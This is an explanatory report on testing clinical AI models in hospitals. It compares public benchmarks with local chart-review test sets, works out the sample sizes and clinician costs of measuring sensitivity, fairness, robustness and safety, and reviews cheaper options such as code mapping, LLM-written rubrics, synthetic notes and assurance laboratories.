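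A benchmark leads a hospital to the wrong model mainly when the leading models have similar scores. Large advantages have often held in new settings. Version 2 of Epic's model beat version 1 at all four health systems. Danu and colleagues also asked clinicians to rate their program on 20 documents, 14 of them invented records and six based on real discharge letters. The average rating was 73%, compared with 26% for a simpler program that used rules and a dictionary. The test had only one questionnaire per language, and the clinicians knew which program they were rating, so it supports the order of the two programs but not the size of the gap.

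Near ties carry over less reliably. The two versions of GatorTron scored almost the same on obstetric and gynaecological notes but differed by 0.11 on Boston notes, and the influenza rules from Utah and Pittsburgh tied in Utah but not in Pittsburgh. In both cases the first test gave no real reason to prefer either system, so it would have been sensible to test both locally.

But a clear lead can reverse too. In Mikkelsen's keyword tests, Nomic was 0.14 ahead of MedCPT on transcribed reports and 0.11 behind it on case reports. MedCPT was trained on searches of PubMed, a database of medical articles, which probably helped it with journal text such as case reports. A hospital should be more cautious about a model's lead if the benchmark resembles the model's training data more than the hospital's own notes do.

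None of these studies ranked the same current language models on both a public benchmark and several hospitals' own records, so we don't know how often choosing a model by its benchmark rank gives a hospital the wrong one.

### The case for shared benchmarks

Shared benchmarks let people compare models that different groups have tested. If one hospital reports a score of 0.85 for its model and another reports 0.80 for a different model, the gap may come from differences in the patients, notes or labels. Running both models on the same cases rules out those explanations. It also prevents a vendor from choosing cases that suit its own product.

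Other people can repeat a test if the data are public. According to MedHELM's instructions, a first small run takes an estimated 15 minutes once the basic software is installed. A hospital can also run MedHELM on its own cases by supplying a prompt, a table of cases with correct answers, and a settings file.

Public benchmarks cost little to run because the labels already exist. Bedi and colleagues estimated that running a model on all 35 benchmarks cost between $805 and $1,806 at May 2025 prices, including fees for the language models that graded the answers. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* defends benchmarks as a cheap and repeatable way to find failures early, as long as nobody treats the results as evidence of abilities that weren't tested.

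Even exam questions can help exclude weak models. Jin, a medical AI researcher, compares them to the licensing exam that medical students must pass before treating patients. Stanford HAI compares relying on exam scores alone to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules. The two comparisons are compatible, because a written test can give good reason to reject a driver without showing that those who pass can steer. But nearly all strong models now pass, and Jin suggests that developers may need harder questions for quick screening.

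Screening models works better with text that resembles clinical records. E5-Mistral-7B does well on a general ranking of embedding models, but with its vendor's recommended settings it came last on Mikkelsen's transcribed reports, with a score of 0.062. Changing how the model combined the numbers for individual words raised its score to 0.344, so a very low score can also result from an unsuitable setting. A hospital could have used any one of Mikkelsen's three collections to discard the weakest five of the 11 main models without losing the best one for either of the other two collections. That would have left six models to test on its own notes.

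## What does a local test set cost, and why does each quality tested add to the bill?

Most of the cost of a local test set is clinicians' time. Running a model on a few thousand charts is cheap, but clinicians have to read those charts to establish the right answers. In the worked example below, measuring the share of asthma patients that one program finds costs about $93,000 in clinicians' reading time. Measuring that share separately in four groups of patients and adding tests of a second task brings the total to about $484,000.

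### The work, in order

The hospital's privacy office first decides who may see the records and where to keep them. An engineer then extracts each chart as it stood when the model would have run. If a chart used to test a readmission model includes a note written after the patient came back, the note can reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict. The extract also has to include everything the model will receive in use, such as nurses' flowsheets.

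Next, the engineer matches local codes, units and field names to the model's inputs. The test should use the same matching as the live system, because cleaner matching would measure the model's performance on data it won't receive in use.

Someone may also have to remove patients' identities, especially if a vendor or outside annotators will see the charts. This can erase the local record-keeping habits that the hospital wants to test. For *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks for AI agents from Stanford patients' records. To protect the patients, they shifted dates and laboratory values, removed some diagnoses and added others, and used a language model to rewrite the notes in a different style. They also converted the data to standard codes. The tasks still test medical reasoning, but they show little about how well a model handles Stanford's own wording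 and codes. A hospital that keeps its test set inside its own secure systems may be able to leave the notes unchanged.

Clinicians then write a labelling guide that defines the condition and gives rules for doubtful charts, and test it on a few examples. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) did this in *JHealthBench-L* before adapting part of HealthBench to Japanese medicine. HealthBench is OpenAI's public collection of health conversations and physician-written rubrics. The Japanese team's guide covers 14 categories of change, including drugs and emergency phone numbers.

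After some training, two readers label each chart independently, and a third person settles any disagreements, which can be common. In the Japanese project, pairs of physicians disagreed on 24% of 911 judgments about whether an AI's response met a rubric criterion. A yes-or-no question about asthma should cause fewer disputes. Double-reading only a sample of the charts, as the Scottish brain scan project did at three health boards, saves time but makes the labels less reliable.

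A finished test set goes out of date. When a hospital changes its templates or software, the old charts no longer look like the ones the model will read. Changes in medical advice can also make a correct answer wrong, and Hisada and colleagues give the example of Japan's 2025 guidelines on high blood pressure.

### How many charts to read

Suppose a hospital expects its program to find 90% of patients with asthma and wants to measure this sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If p is the sensitivity, d is the margin of error and n is the number of patients with asthma in the test set, then

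d = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 139

Only patients with asthma count towards sensitivity. If 5% of patients have it, the hospital has to read about 2,780 random charts (139 / 0.05) to find 139 of them. With two readers who each spend 10 minutes on a chart and cost $100 an hour, the reading takes 927 hours and costs about $93,000. If they disagree on one chart in ten, and a third clinician spends 15 minutes on each of those at the same rate, that adds about $7,000. The Mayo asthma study had 97 true cases, which gives its sensitivity a margin of error of just over 5 percentage points.

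In general,

cost = fixed costs + charts × readers × hours per chart × hourly wage

The steps before the reading starts have a fixed cost. The rest of the cost depends mostly on how rare the condition is and how precise the answer has to be.

| Patients with the condition | Charts, to within 5 points | Reading cost | Charts, to within 10 points | Reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13,900 | $463,000 | 3,500 | $117,000 |
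| 5% | 2,780 | $93,000 | 700 | $23,000 |
| 20% | 695 | $23,000 | 175 | $6,000 |

A 50-bed hospital needs about as many charts as a 500-bed one, because the calculation hardly depends on hospital size. The smaller hospital may take years to see 139 patients with a rare condition.

Other measures of accuracy are much cheaper. About 2,640 of the 2,780 charts belong to patients without asthma, enough to measure a specificity of 95% to within 1 point. To measure PPV, the hospital only has to read charts that the program flagged. If about 90% of the flags are correct, reading 139 flagged charts measures PPV to within 5 points and costs about $4,600. For some models the labels are free, because the EHR already records whether a patient missed an appointment or died in hospital.

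### Reading only the likely charts

The hospital could save money by reading the charts of patients who are more likely to have asthma, such as those with an asthma code. Suppose 10% of patients have the code and 40% of those actually have asthma. Reading the charts of 348 patients with the code would find about 139 who have asthma and cost about $11,600.

But only four fifths of patients with asthma have a code for it. The others may lack one because their physicians wrote "suspected asthma", and the program probably misses more of them too. If it finds 95% of the coded patients with asthma and 70% of the uncoded ones, its true sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. The cheap test, which relies on codes to find patients with asthma, would give about 0.95. That bias of about 0.05 is as large as the margin of error the hospital was paying for.

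To correct this, the hospital can also read a random sample of the uncoded charts and weight the two groups by their real sizes. However, only about 1 in 90 uncoded patients has asthma, and each one in the sample represents many others, so chance differences in a few charts can change the result a lot. Getting back to a margin of 5 points takes at least 2,320 charts, about 530 coded and 1,790 uncoded. Reading them costs $77,000, only a sixth less than reading random charts.

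A broader search could save more. If a search for codes, inhalers and words such as "wheeze" picked out 20% of patients and caught everyone with asthma, the hospital would need to read only 556 charts, for about $18,500. But it is difficult to check that the search catches everyone. If clinicians read 300 of the charts the search left out and found no asthma, up to about 1% of the patients left out could still have it. At that rate, the search would miss about one in seven patients with asthma.

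### What three projects spent

Three projects from 2026 published enough detail to estimate how much clinician time a test case takes. All three involved more complicated judgments than deciding whether a patient has asthma.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of building a local test set. The researchers tested Hyperscribe, an AI scribe from the EHR vendor Canvas Medical. Canvas funded the work and employs some of the researchers. They built 736 test cases from recordings of real visits and generated another 87 with a language model. For each case, two clinicians separately read the transcript and the patient's history, picked the best and worst of several machine-written notes, and wrote a rubric. The researchers accepted a rubric only if it reliably scored the best note above the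 worst.

Twenty clinicians logged 919 hours, including training, over five months. At $100 an hour, that time costs about $92,000, almost the same as the reading in the asthma example. The study's figure of about $29.50 per clinician-written rubric counts every rubric that passed the check. The benchmark uses only about half of those, so each rubric in use cost about $56.

The computing needed to build the cases cost much less, $317 for the real ones and $3 for the invented ones, excluding engineers' salaries. Canvas already had the recordings and had designed the database, so it probably had much less extraction and matching to do than a hospital testing another company's scribe. The 736 real cases come from only 168 patients, so they contain less independent information than cases from 736 different patients would.

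Hisada and colleagues budgeted an hour per case, with 30 minutes for a specialist to adapt the conversation and rubric and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers. That comes to about 80 hours for 80 cases, for which the physicians were paid about 860,000 yen (around $5,700 at 150 yen to the dollar). These hours were planned rather than recorded, and they appear to leave out the time the research team spent developing the guide and settling disagreements.

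The Japanese project avoided several expensive steps. The conversations were already public and contained no real patients' data, so nobody had to extract or anonymise anything. A language model drafted the changes, and the specialists had to rewrite only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. But the borrowed rubrics contained mistakes. In a case about an antidepressant, a response could gain 7 points for suggesting that the patient skip a dose and lose 10 for the same advice. A hospital that adapts someone else's test still has to pay clinicians to check for such mistakes.

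For PhysicianBench, 11 clinicians reviewed the tasks in sessions of about 20 minutes, and each task needed at least two rounds on average. That comes to at least 67 hours for 100 tasks, not counting selecting them from 185 candidates and building them. The reviewers also had a head start because each task came from a real request for advice that a specialist had already answered during ordinary care.

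| | Shah and colleagues | Hisada and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 823 | 80, of which 79 kept | 100 |
| Clinicians | 20 | 8 | 11 |
| Clinician hours | 919, logged | About 80, planned | At least 67, estimated |
| Minutes per case | 67 | 60 | At least 40 |
| Starting material | The vendor's own recordings | A public benchmark | Specialists' existing answers |

These durations are two to three times the 20 minutes per chart in the asthma example, which is plausible because writing or checking a rubric takes longer than answering yes or no. But none of the three projects involved a hospital starting from nothing, so a hospital should expect to spend more than these figures, particularly on privacy, extraction and matching.

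### What each evaluation dimension adds

The hospital in the asthma example has paid $93,000 and knows the program's sensitivity. The added cost of testing another quality depends on whether the hospital can reuse the labels.

The hospital can test accuracy and calibration on the same charts. If the program gives each patient a probability of asthma, the hospital can add up the probabilities for all 2,780 patients and compare the total with the 139 who have it. Chance could move the observed number by up to about 16% either way, so this check would detect a serious error but not a small one. It works only if the hospital picks the charts at random, or picks targeted ones and weights them correctly.

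A fairness test can reuse the existing labels but needs more of them. To measure sensitivity to within 5 points in each of four patient groups, the hospital needs 139 patients with asthma in every group. If asthma is equally common in all four, the hospital must read 11,120 charts for about $371,000, four times the original cost. Sampling each group separately avoids reading even more charts to find enough patients in the smallest group. But if a group makes up 5% of patients, the hospital needs records for 55,600 patients to find 2,780 from that group, and many hospitals don't have records for that many patients.

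Even then, the difference between two groups has a wider margin of error than the figure for each group, at 0.05 × √2, or about 7 points. That would be small enough to detect the median gap of 9 points in Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara's mortality models, but not a gap of 5. A hospital that accepts a margin of 10 points in each group can test all four for about $93,000, but it could miss a difference of 14 points.

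Robustness costs less to test because the hospital can reuse charts whose answers it already knows. It alters them, for example by misspelling "wheezing" or moving a paragraph, and checks whether the program's answer changes. The labels stay valid as long as the alterations don't change the facts. A language model can make the alterations, but someone has to check them because rephrased notes can lose details. If a clinician spends two minutes on each of three altered versions of the 139 asthma charts, the checking costs about $1,400.

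Suppose the hospital also wants a language model to draft discharge letters. The asthma labels are almost useless for this task, because a letter can correctly state that the patient has asthma and still leave out her new inhaler. Clinicians therefore have to judge the letters or write a rubric for each patient. Stanford HAI's *Large language models in healthcare* describes an earlier test on real records, MedAlign, in which physicians spent many hours reviewing responses and it was difficult to measure how well the physicians agreed.

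But every discharged patient provides a usable case, so the hospital doesn't have to read 20 charts to find one. If about 90% of the letters are acceptable, the hospital could measure each group's share to within 5 percentage points with 139 letters from each of the four groups. At 67 minutes per case, as in the Hyperscribe study, those 556 cases would cost about $62,000.

A rubric also saves money later because clinicians don't have to judge every new version of the model from scratch. In the Hyperscribe study, retesting a version cost about $3,600 in computing, which paid for ten notes per case and for a language model to score them. But some important things are hard to put in a rubric. The clinicians found treatment plans particularly hard, and one reviewer complained of having to find "a distinction without a difference" between notes of similar quality.

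Safety is expensive to test because serious errors are rare. If the true rate of an error is r, the chance of seeing none in n letters is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 letter in 500 omits a drug allergy or has a similarly dangerous fault, the hospital must check 1,500 letters and find no such errors. With two readers at 10 minutes each per letter, that costs $50,000. If they find one error, they have to check more letters to support the same claim. Finding no errors in 80 letters would be compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

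The hospital can target this test as well. A letter can leave out an allergy only if the patient has one, so the hospital finds more omissions per hour by reading only the letters of patients with allergies. But the result then applies only to those patients, and it doesn't cover other dangers, such as a wrong dose.

| Test | New material to judge | Clinician hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma program: sensitivity to within 5 points | 2,780 charts | 927 | $93,000 |
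| Calibration | None | 0 | $0 |
| The same precision in four patient groups | 8,340 more charts | 2,780 | $278,000 |
| Robustness to three alterations | 417 altered charts | 14 | $1,400 |
| Discharge letters: quality in four patient groups | 556 cases | 621 | $62,000 |
| Serious errors in fewer than 1 letter in 500 | 1,500 letters | 500 | $50,000 |
| Total | | 4,842 | $484,000 |

The total excludes the fixed costs, the cost of settling disagreements, and upkeep. If the hospital replaced a fifth of the original 2,780 charts, for example, upkeep would cost about $18,500 each year that it did so.

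More than half of the bill comes from checking fairness in the asthma test, because that requires many patients with an uncommon condition in every group. The second task costs less than a third as much as the first, even though it needs entirely new judgments. If the second task were to find another condition that also affects 5% of patients, the hospital could reuse the same 11,120 charts. Having both readers answer a second question while they have each chart open might take each reader another four minutes per chart, which would add about $148,000. Rereading the charts later would add $371,000.

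### How many hospitals test their own models

Many American hospitals report testing models on their own data, although the surveys don't cover how many charts the hospitals read. A study by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*, reported by Healthcare Dive in January 2025, used survey answers from 2023 and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

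*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% on the same measure in 2023. The share that had done so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The survey also covered evaluation or monitoring after a model goes into use.

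| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |

The gap in local testing between independent hospitals and members of a health system is much wider than the gap between small and large hospitals. A small hospital in a system can share the cost of a test set. The survey also counted tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so some small hospitals may have answered yes although none of their own patients were in the test. A result for the whole system may not apply to each member hospital, as was the case with Epic's deterioration index at Yale New Haven.

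The survey percentages probably overstate how much hospitals know about their models. A hospital could truthfully answer yes after reading a few dozen charts or comparing a model's output with billing codes. One careful measurement of sensitivity costs $93,000, so it seems unlikely that most hospitals have made one for most of their models. Only about half of the hospitals answered the survey, and 21% of those with predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had tested it for bias.

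These questions also covered only predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. Hospitals with any AI used it for an average of 9.4 of the 16 purposes on the survey's list, and 34% of all hospitals used it to write discharge summaries for patients. The study doesn't report how many hospitals had tested these tools on their own records.

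Independent hospitals test less, but they are also less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 37% had it, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems. Given the testing rates in each group, about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system hospitals were using predictive AI without reporting that they had tested most of it for accuracy.

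## Can a hospital get local evidence for less?

In the asthma example, clinicians' time costs about $33 a chart, and measuring one program's sensitivity takes 2,780 charts. A hospital can try to reduce the amount of chart reading or use results that someone else has paid for, but either approach leaves some local difference untested.

| Way of saving | What it removes from the bill | Local difference it can miss |
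|---|---|---|
| Mapping records to shared codes | Some of the engineer's matching | Staff who never enter the code |
| Importing a case definition from another site | Months of development | Notes that the program can't find or read |
| Rubrics written by a language model | Most of the clinicians' writing time | What local clinicians want in a note |
| Labels drafted by a program | Part of the reading time | Cases that the program and the reader both miss |
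| Synthetic notes | Privacy work, extraction and labelling | Habits that nobody thought to imitate |
| Testing by an outside laboratory | Nearly everything | Anything specific to the hospital |

### Shared codes

American hospitals can choose among 87 diagnosis codes for urinary tract infection. An engineer can replace them all with one broader code, and do the same for drugs and laboratory tests. Kiser (2022), in *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability*, tested whether such grouping helps a model trained at the University of Utah, which used Epic, work at Intermountain Healthcare, which used Cerner. The models detect infections after surgery rather than predict them, because they use data from the 30 days after the operation. The researchers trained them on 70% of 5,775 operations at Utah, then tested them on the rest and on 15,434 operations at Intermountain.

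Of the 9,559 codes and other items in the Utah training data, 45% never appeared at Intermountain. Grouping the 9,559 items reduced them to 805 groups, all of which appeared at both Utah and Intermountain.

| AUROC | Original codes, Utah | Original codes, Intermountain | Grouped codes, Utah | Grouped codes, Intermountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical site infection | 0.906 | 0.763 | 0.904 | 0.833 |
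| Pneumonia | 0.953 | 0.683 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
| Sepsis | 0.964 | 0.890 | 0.948 | 0.883 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.936 | 0.929 |

Grouping cut the average drop from 0.12 to 0.04. But three quarters of that improvement comes from pneumonia, and Utah had only 44 pneumonia cases for both training and testing. For sepsis and urinary tract infections, grouping barely changed the drop. Discarding the codes that Intermountain never used gave about 90% of grouping's improvement for pneumonia and half of its improvement for surgical site infections. With grouping, though, a developer needn't know the next hospital's codes in advance.

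A hospital still has to check the result after mapping codes, because mapping doesn't correct the alarm threshold. With grouped codes, the sepsis model ranked Intermountain's patients well, but its F1 fell from 0.42 at Utah to 0.09 because the threshold was wrong for the new hospital. With the original codes, F1 was 0.05, which is what a program would get by flagging everyone when 2.6% of patients have sepsis (2 × 0.026 / 1.026).

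Mapping also doesn't reduce the amount of chart reading. The researchers matched diagnoses and laboratory tests by hand, and they left out free text. Grouping codes can't add one that staff never entered, so Toronto's records would still list far fewer abnormal blood results as diagnoses than Stanford's.

A hospital may save more by reusing existing chart reviews, as the study did for its labels. Both hospitals in the study belong to a national surgical quality programme with more than 450 members, in which trained reviewers, usually nurses, read charts and apply the same definitions of infection at every hospital. A hospital that already pays for such reviews can test an infection model without having more charts read, at least for the operations that the reviewers cover.

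### Case definitions that move between sites

Text is harder to standardise than codes. In a one-year pilot in 2019 and 2020, nine sites in the eMERGE network added text searches to six existing case definitions, for conditions such as lupus, eczema and inherited high cholesterol. One site developed each definition, at least one other checked it against charts, and other sites then installed it. According to *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing*, development and checking took six months or more, and installation took weeks. A definition based on heart tracings took 11 months to develop and check, and one to three weeks to install.

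Those weeks covered installation and did not include a new chart review. The sites that checked the definitions read a median of 65 charts, which would cost about $2,200 at $33 each. If half of those patients had the condition, a sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Adding text usually helped. For lupus, sensitivity rose from 79% to 91%, while PPV fell from 99% to 96%. But some definitions had faults at other sites that nobody could have predicted from the developing site's charts. A definition for patients with both asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease did worse at the second site, possibly because its model counted how often certain features appeared, which depends on how many notes the staff write as well as on the patient's illness. At another site, many dermatology records were on paper, so the eczema definition missed many patients.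 Some sites' notes also contained general leaflets for patients, which caused errors.

The sites also had trouble finding the right documents. A definition might require "radiology notes", but the sites had no common category for them, so staff had to search their own document types by hand. Standard lists of note types exist, but the network considers adopting one impractical because hospitals have no clear criteria for choosing, and the work would be slow, expensive and hard to undo if they chose badly. Even if hospitals agreed on the names of note types, their templates would still differ. The network suggests starting with more regular parts of the record, such as problem lists and medication lists.

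These programs predate current language models. One program classified "atrial fibrillation/flutter is no longer present" as a positive case, and current models should handle such phrases better. But they don't help with records on paper, and someone still has to choose which documents to give them.

For future projects, the network proposes that the sites label their charts at the start. Each site would draw 100 to 200 patients, for instance from those with at least one relevant code, and aim for 50 confirmed cases. Developers could then revise a program and retest it at both sites without asking clinicians to read more charts. This spreads the cost of one chart review over many versions. However, sampling by code leaves out patients without one, and repeated revision against the same 50 cases will make the final score too high.

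### Rubrics written by a language model

When a model's output is prose, much of the clinicians' time goes into writing rubrics. The team that tested the Hyperscribe scribe also tested whether a language model could write them. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clinicians' 3,108 accepted rubrics cost about $29.50 each, while OpenAI's o3 wrote one rubric for each of the 823 cases for about $14 in total, or $0.02 each.

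A typical rubric lists five things that a note should do, each with a weight w. A scoring model judges how far the note satisfies each one, from s = 0 to s = 1, and the score is

score = 100 × (sum of w × s) / (sum of w)

If a rubric gives 5 points for recording a new inhaler and 3 for recording the night-time symptoms, a note that records the inhaler and half the symptoms scores 100 × (5 + 1.5) / 8, or about 81.

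The researchers scored ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe and compared the rankings that different rubrics produced. The table gives the median Kendall's tau, where 1 again means identical rankings.

| Version | Median score of the notes | Agreement between two clinicians' rubrics | Agreement between a clinician's and the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
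| 2 | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's (tau of 0.42 to 0.46) at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (0.38 to 0.43). But the agreement between clinicians is a low standard. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put 71% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing.

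Shah and colleagues explain the change in two ways. They say the notes became so good that most scored near the maximum, which made them harder to rank and reduced agreement between clinicians. They also infer that the model's rubrics improved, because agreement with the model held steady or rose over the same period. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so only the notes changed across the seven versions. Perhaps the good notes differed mainly in completeness and repetition, which every rubric had to cover, whoever wrote it.

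A hospital trying an unfamiliar product may well face the same situation as with the first four versions, where the notes varied widely in quality and the model's rubrics were a clearly worse substitute for a second clinician.

The researchers also didn't test the model's rubrics as they had tested the clinicians'. They accepted a clinician's rubric only if it reliably scored that clinician's favorite note above his or her least favorite, and only about half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Clinicians didn't rank the ten notes themselves, so the agreement figures compare only rubrics applied by the same scoring software.

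Hyperscribe's maker funded this comparison too. All the notes came from one product in one EHR. The model's rubrics measured only whether a note faithfully recorded the visit, so a note could score 100% even if the treatment plan it recorded was bad.

Still, a clinician's rubric costs about a thousand times as much as a model's, so it makes sense to mix the two, as Shah and colleagues recommend. Two clinicians could each write rubrics for the same 100 cases for a total of about $11,000, at the actual cost of $56 per rubric in use. A model could write rubrics for those cases and 700 more, and the hospital could use the model's rubrics if they ranked the notes in the first 100 cases much as the clinicians' did. Someone would still have to tell the model about local preferences, such as one department wanting the treatment plan at the top.

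### Labels drafted by a program

Clinicians can read faster if a program marks up each chart first and they only correct its markings, a method known as pre-annotation. If it halved the reading time in the asthma example, it would save about $46,000. The danger is anchoring, where a reader who has seen the program's answer tends to accept it.

Anchoring biases the program's score upwards. Suppose a program finds 80 of 100 patients with asthma, and the readers who correct its work notice 12 of the 20 it missed. The labels now include 92 patients, so the program's sensitivity appears to be 80 / 92, or 87%, instead of 80%. Readers who start from an unmarked chart also overlook patients, but not necessarily the same ones, so their mistakes may not bias the score. If they missed 8 patients at random, the program would on average still find 80% of the remaining 92.

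The Scottish brain scan labels probably have this fault. In the Hyperscribe project, clinicians could start from a partly completed rubric. This may have made their rubrics more alike, and the published agreement figures don't separate the rubrics that started this way from the others.

A hospital can reduce the bias by drafting labels with a different program from the one it is testing, although both programs may fail to read a scanned letter. It can also measure how carefully its clinicians check the drafts. An engineer could delete the program's correct finding from 50 asthma charts before the clinicians see them. If the clinicians restored only 30 of the findings, they would probably notice at most about 60% of the program's real misses, because the patients it finds tend to be easier to spot than those it misses. Clinicians could instead reread a random tenth of the charts without the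 markings, but this would be less informative because those 278 charts would include only about 14 patients with asthma.

### Synthetic notes

An invented note contains no patient's data, and its writer can decide the correct answer in advance. A hospital that tests with invented notes therefore doesn't need a privacy review or data extraction, or, for simple questions, labelling.

A real test set is a sample from P(x | z, h), the distribution of records that hospital h produces for patients in state z, while a synthetic set is a sample from someone's guess at that distribution. Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, use 498,000 template-based synthetic notes to demonstrate a documentation scheme. They warn that such notes may lack an institution's jargon, rare identifiers and long, complicated histories. Synthetic notes can also be too uniform,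 as Mikkelsen's were. A designer who asks for a realistic progress note is unlikely to get one with a two-day-old line about imaging that contradicts the rest of the chart.

Synthetic notes are most useful when a hospital already has a specific problem in mind. If its template has the question "History of asthma?" with the answer on the next line, staff can generate 200 notes in that format and check whether the program misreads them. They can also generate notes for patients with rare allergies, since real examples might take years to collect. These tests show which mistakes the program can make, but the hospital needs real notes to estimate how often it will make them.

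### Sharing the work

Several hospitals can share a labelling guide and scoring software, run the test on their own computers and exchange only the results. The eMERGE sites handled their text programs this way, so they didn't have to send patients' notes to the developers. This approach reduces privacy and legal work, but each site still needs labelled charts.

Suppose ten hospitals each read 278 charts for the asthma test, at a cost of about $9,300 per hospital. Together, the charts would include about 139 patients with asthma, enough to measure the program's average sensitivity to within 5 percentage points if the hospitals are alike. But each hospital would have only about 14 of them, so its own estimate would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The Scottish collection has the same limitation at its smaller boards for all but the most common findings.

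Outside laboratories would save hospitals more. In 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he didn't know of a single American health system capable of the validation needed, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, planned to help through outside laboratories. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* proposed that such laboratories test models by common methods and share their reports widely. CHAI's head, Brian Anderson, said in Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* that the aim was to support both external and local validation at large and small health systems. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*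 describes another idea, which was to give each laboratory data that represented its part of the country.

CHAI abandoned the laboratories in early 2025. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Anderson attributes the decision to hospitals caring more about monitoring models after installation than about testing them before purchase. One of the country's richest hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI's members were also still debating who would pay for the tests. In October 2025, after CHAI's decision, two senior federal health officials wrote that taxpayers would not fund such laboratories, which makes a national network less likely.

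CHAI turned to partnerships with companies instead. One of them, BeeKeeperAI, runs vendors' models on heart failure data from Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, inside a secure platform. In 2025 its chief executive said that a simple test might take a week or two and that the price depends on the data, the time and the model's complexity. But Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that vendors can decide whether to publish their results, so hospitals may see mainly the favorable ones. The service also couldn't test a model on the buyer's own data.

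The American Heart Association opened a similar laboratory with the company Dandelion Health in October 2025 for models that predict heart conditions, as Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* reports. The association now calls it AI TORCH. In July 2026 DAIC (2026) carried an announcement from Ultromics, whose heart failure software the laboratory had assessed. Ultromics's chief commercial officer praised the assessment for using independent data. Independent data is an advantage over a vendor's own test, but a buyer's records may also differ from Dandelion's.

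Hospitals can also buy help with testing on their own data. Slides from CHAI in January 2026 list local validation among its partners' services. Such tools can extract data and compute scores, but the hospital still needs reference labels and somewhere to run the tools. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey which found that 93% of health systems were using AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

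Other American schemes focus more on oversight than on scores. In June 2026 Fierce Healthcare reported that the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, had launched an AI certification open to any healthcare organisation. ECRI, a nonprofit, is looking for hospitals to help it and the FDA track AI devices after installation, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Several states are setting up sandboxes, or supervised settings for trying out healthcare AI. Anderson believes the industry's biggest obstacle is now a lack of proof that the tools work, Hughes reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (2026).

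### How much local testing is enough?

Researchers broadly agree that one good external result doesn't establish how well a model will perform elsewhere. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time, so a model's performance will too. *From bedside to bench* likewise holds that no tool is ever fully validated. Researchers disagree about what each hospital must therefore do itself.

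Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that every site should test a model before using it and at intervals afterwards. Many models rely on inputs that reflect how a hospital works as well as its patients' biology. They say that if a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They would test the model on past records first, then run it in silent mode, where clinicians don't see its predictions for current patients.

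Youssef and colleagues borrow the idea of constant retesting from the software industry. It suits models whose labels are free, such as those that predict death. But clinicians have to read charts to label the asthma cases, so each full repeat of that test costs another $93,000. They also suggest tuning the model on data from the silent phase, but the hospital would then need fresh cases to test the tuned version. They cite differences in how clinicians react to a model as one reason for local testing, but a silent test can't measure those reactions.

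Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, also put local testing first. They argue that the harm to patients, liability and lost trust from one failed deployment outweigh the cost of carefully testing several successful ones, but they give no figures. The claim is plausible for a sepsis alarm, but less so for a program that counts asthma patients for a research project. They have better evidence for repeating the tests, citing a study that followed four models across 1.83 million records for two and a half years and found a gradual decline in performance, most noticeable at one year.

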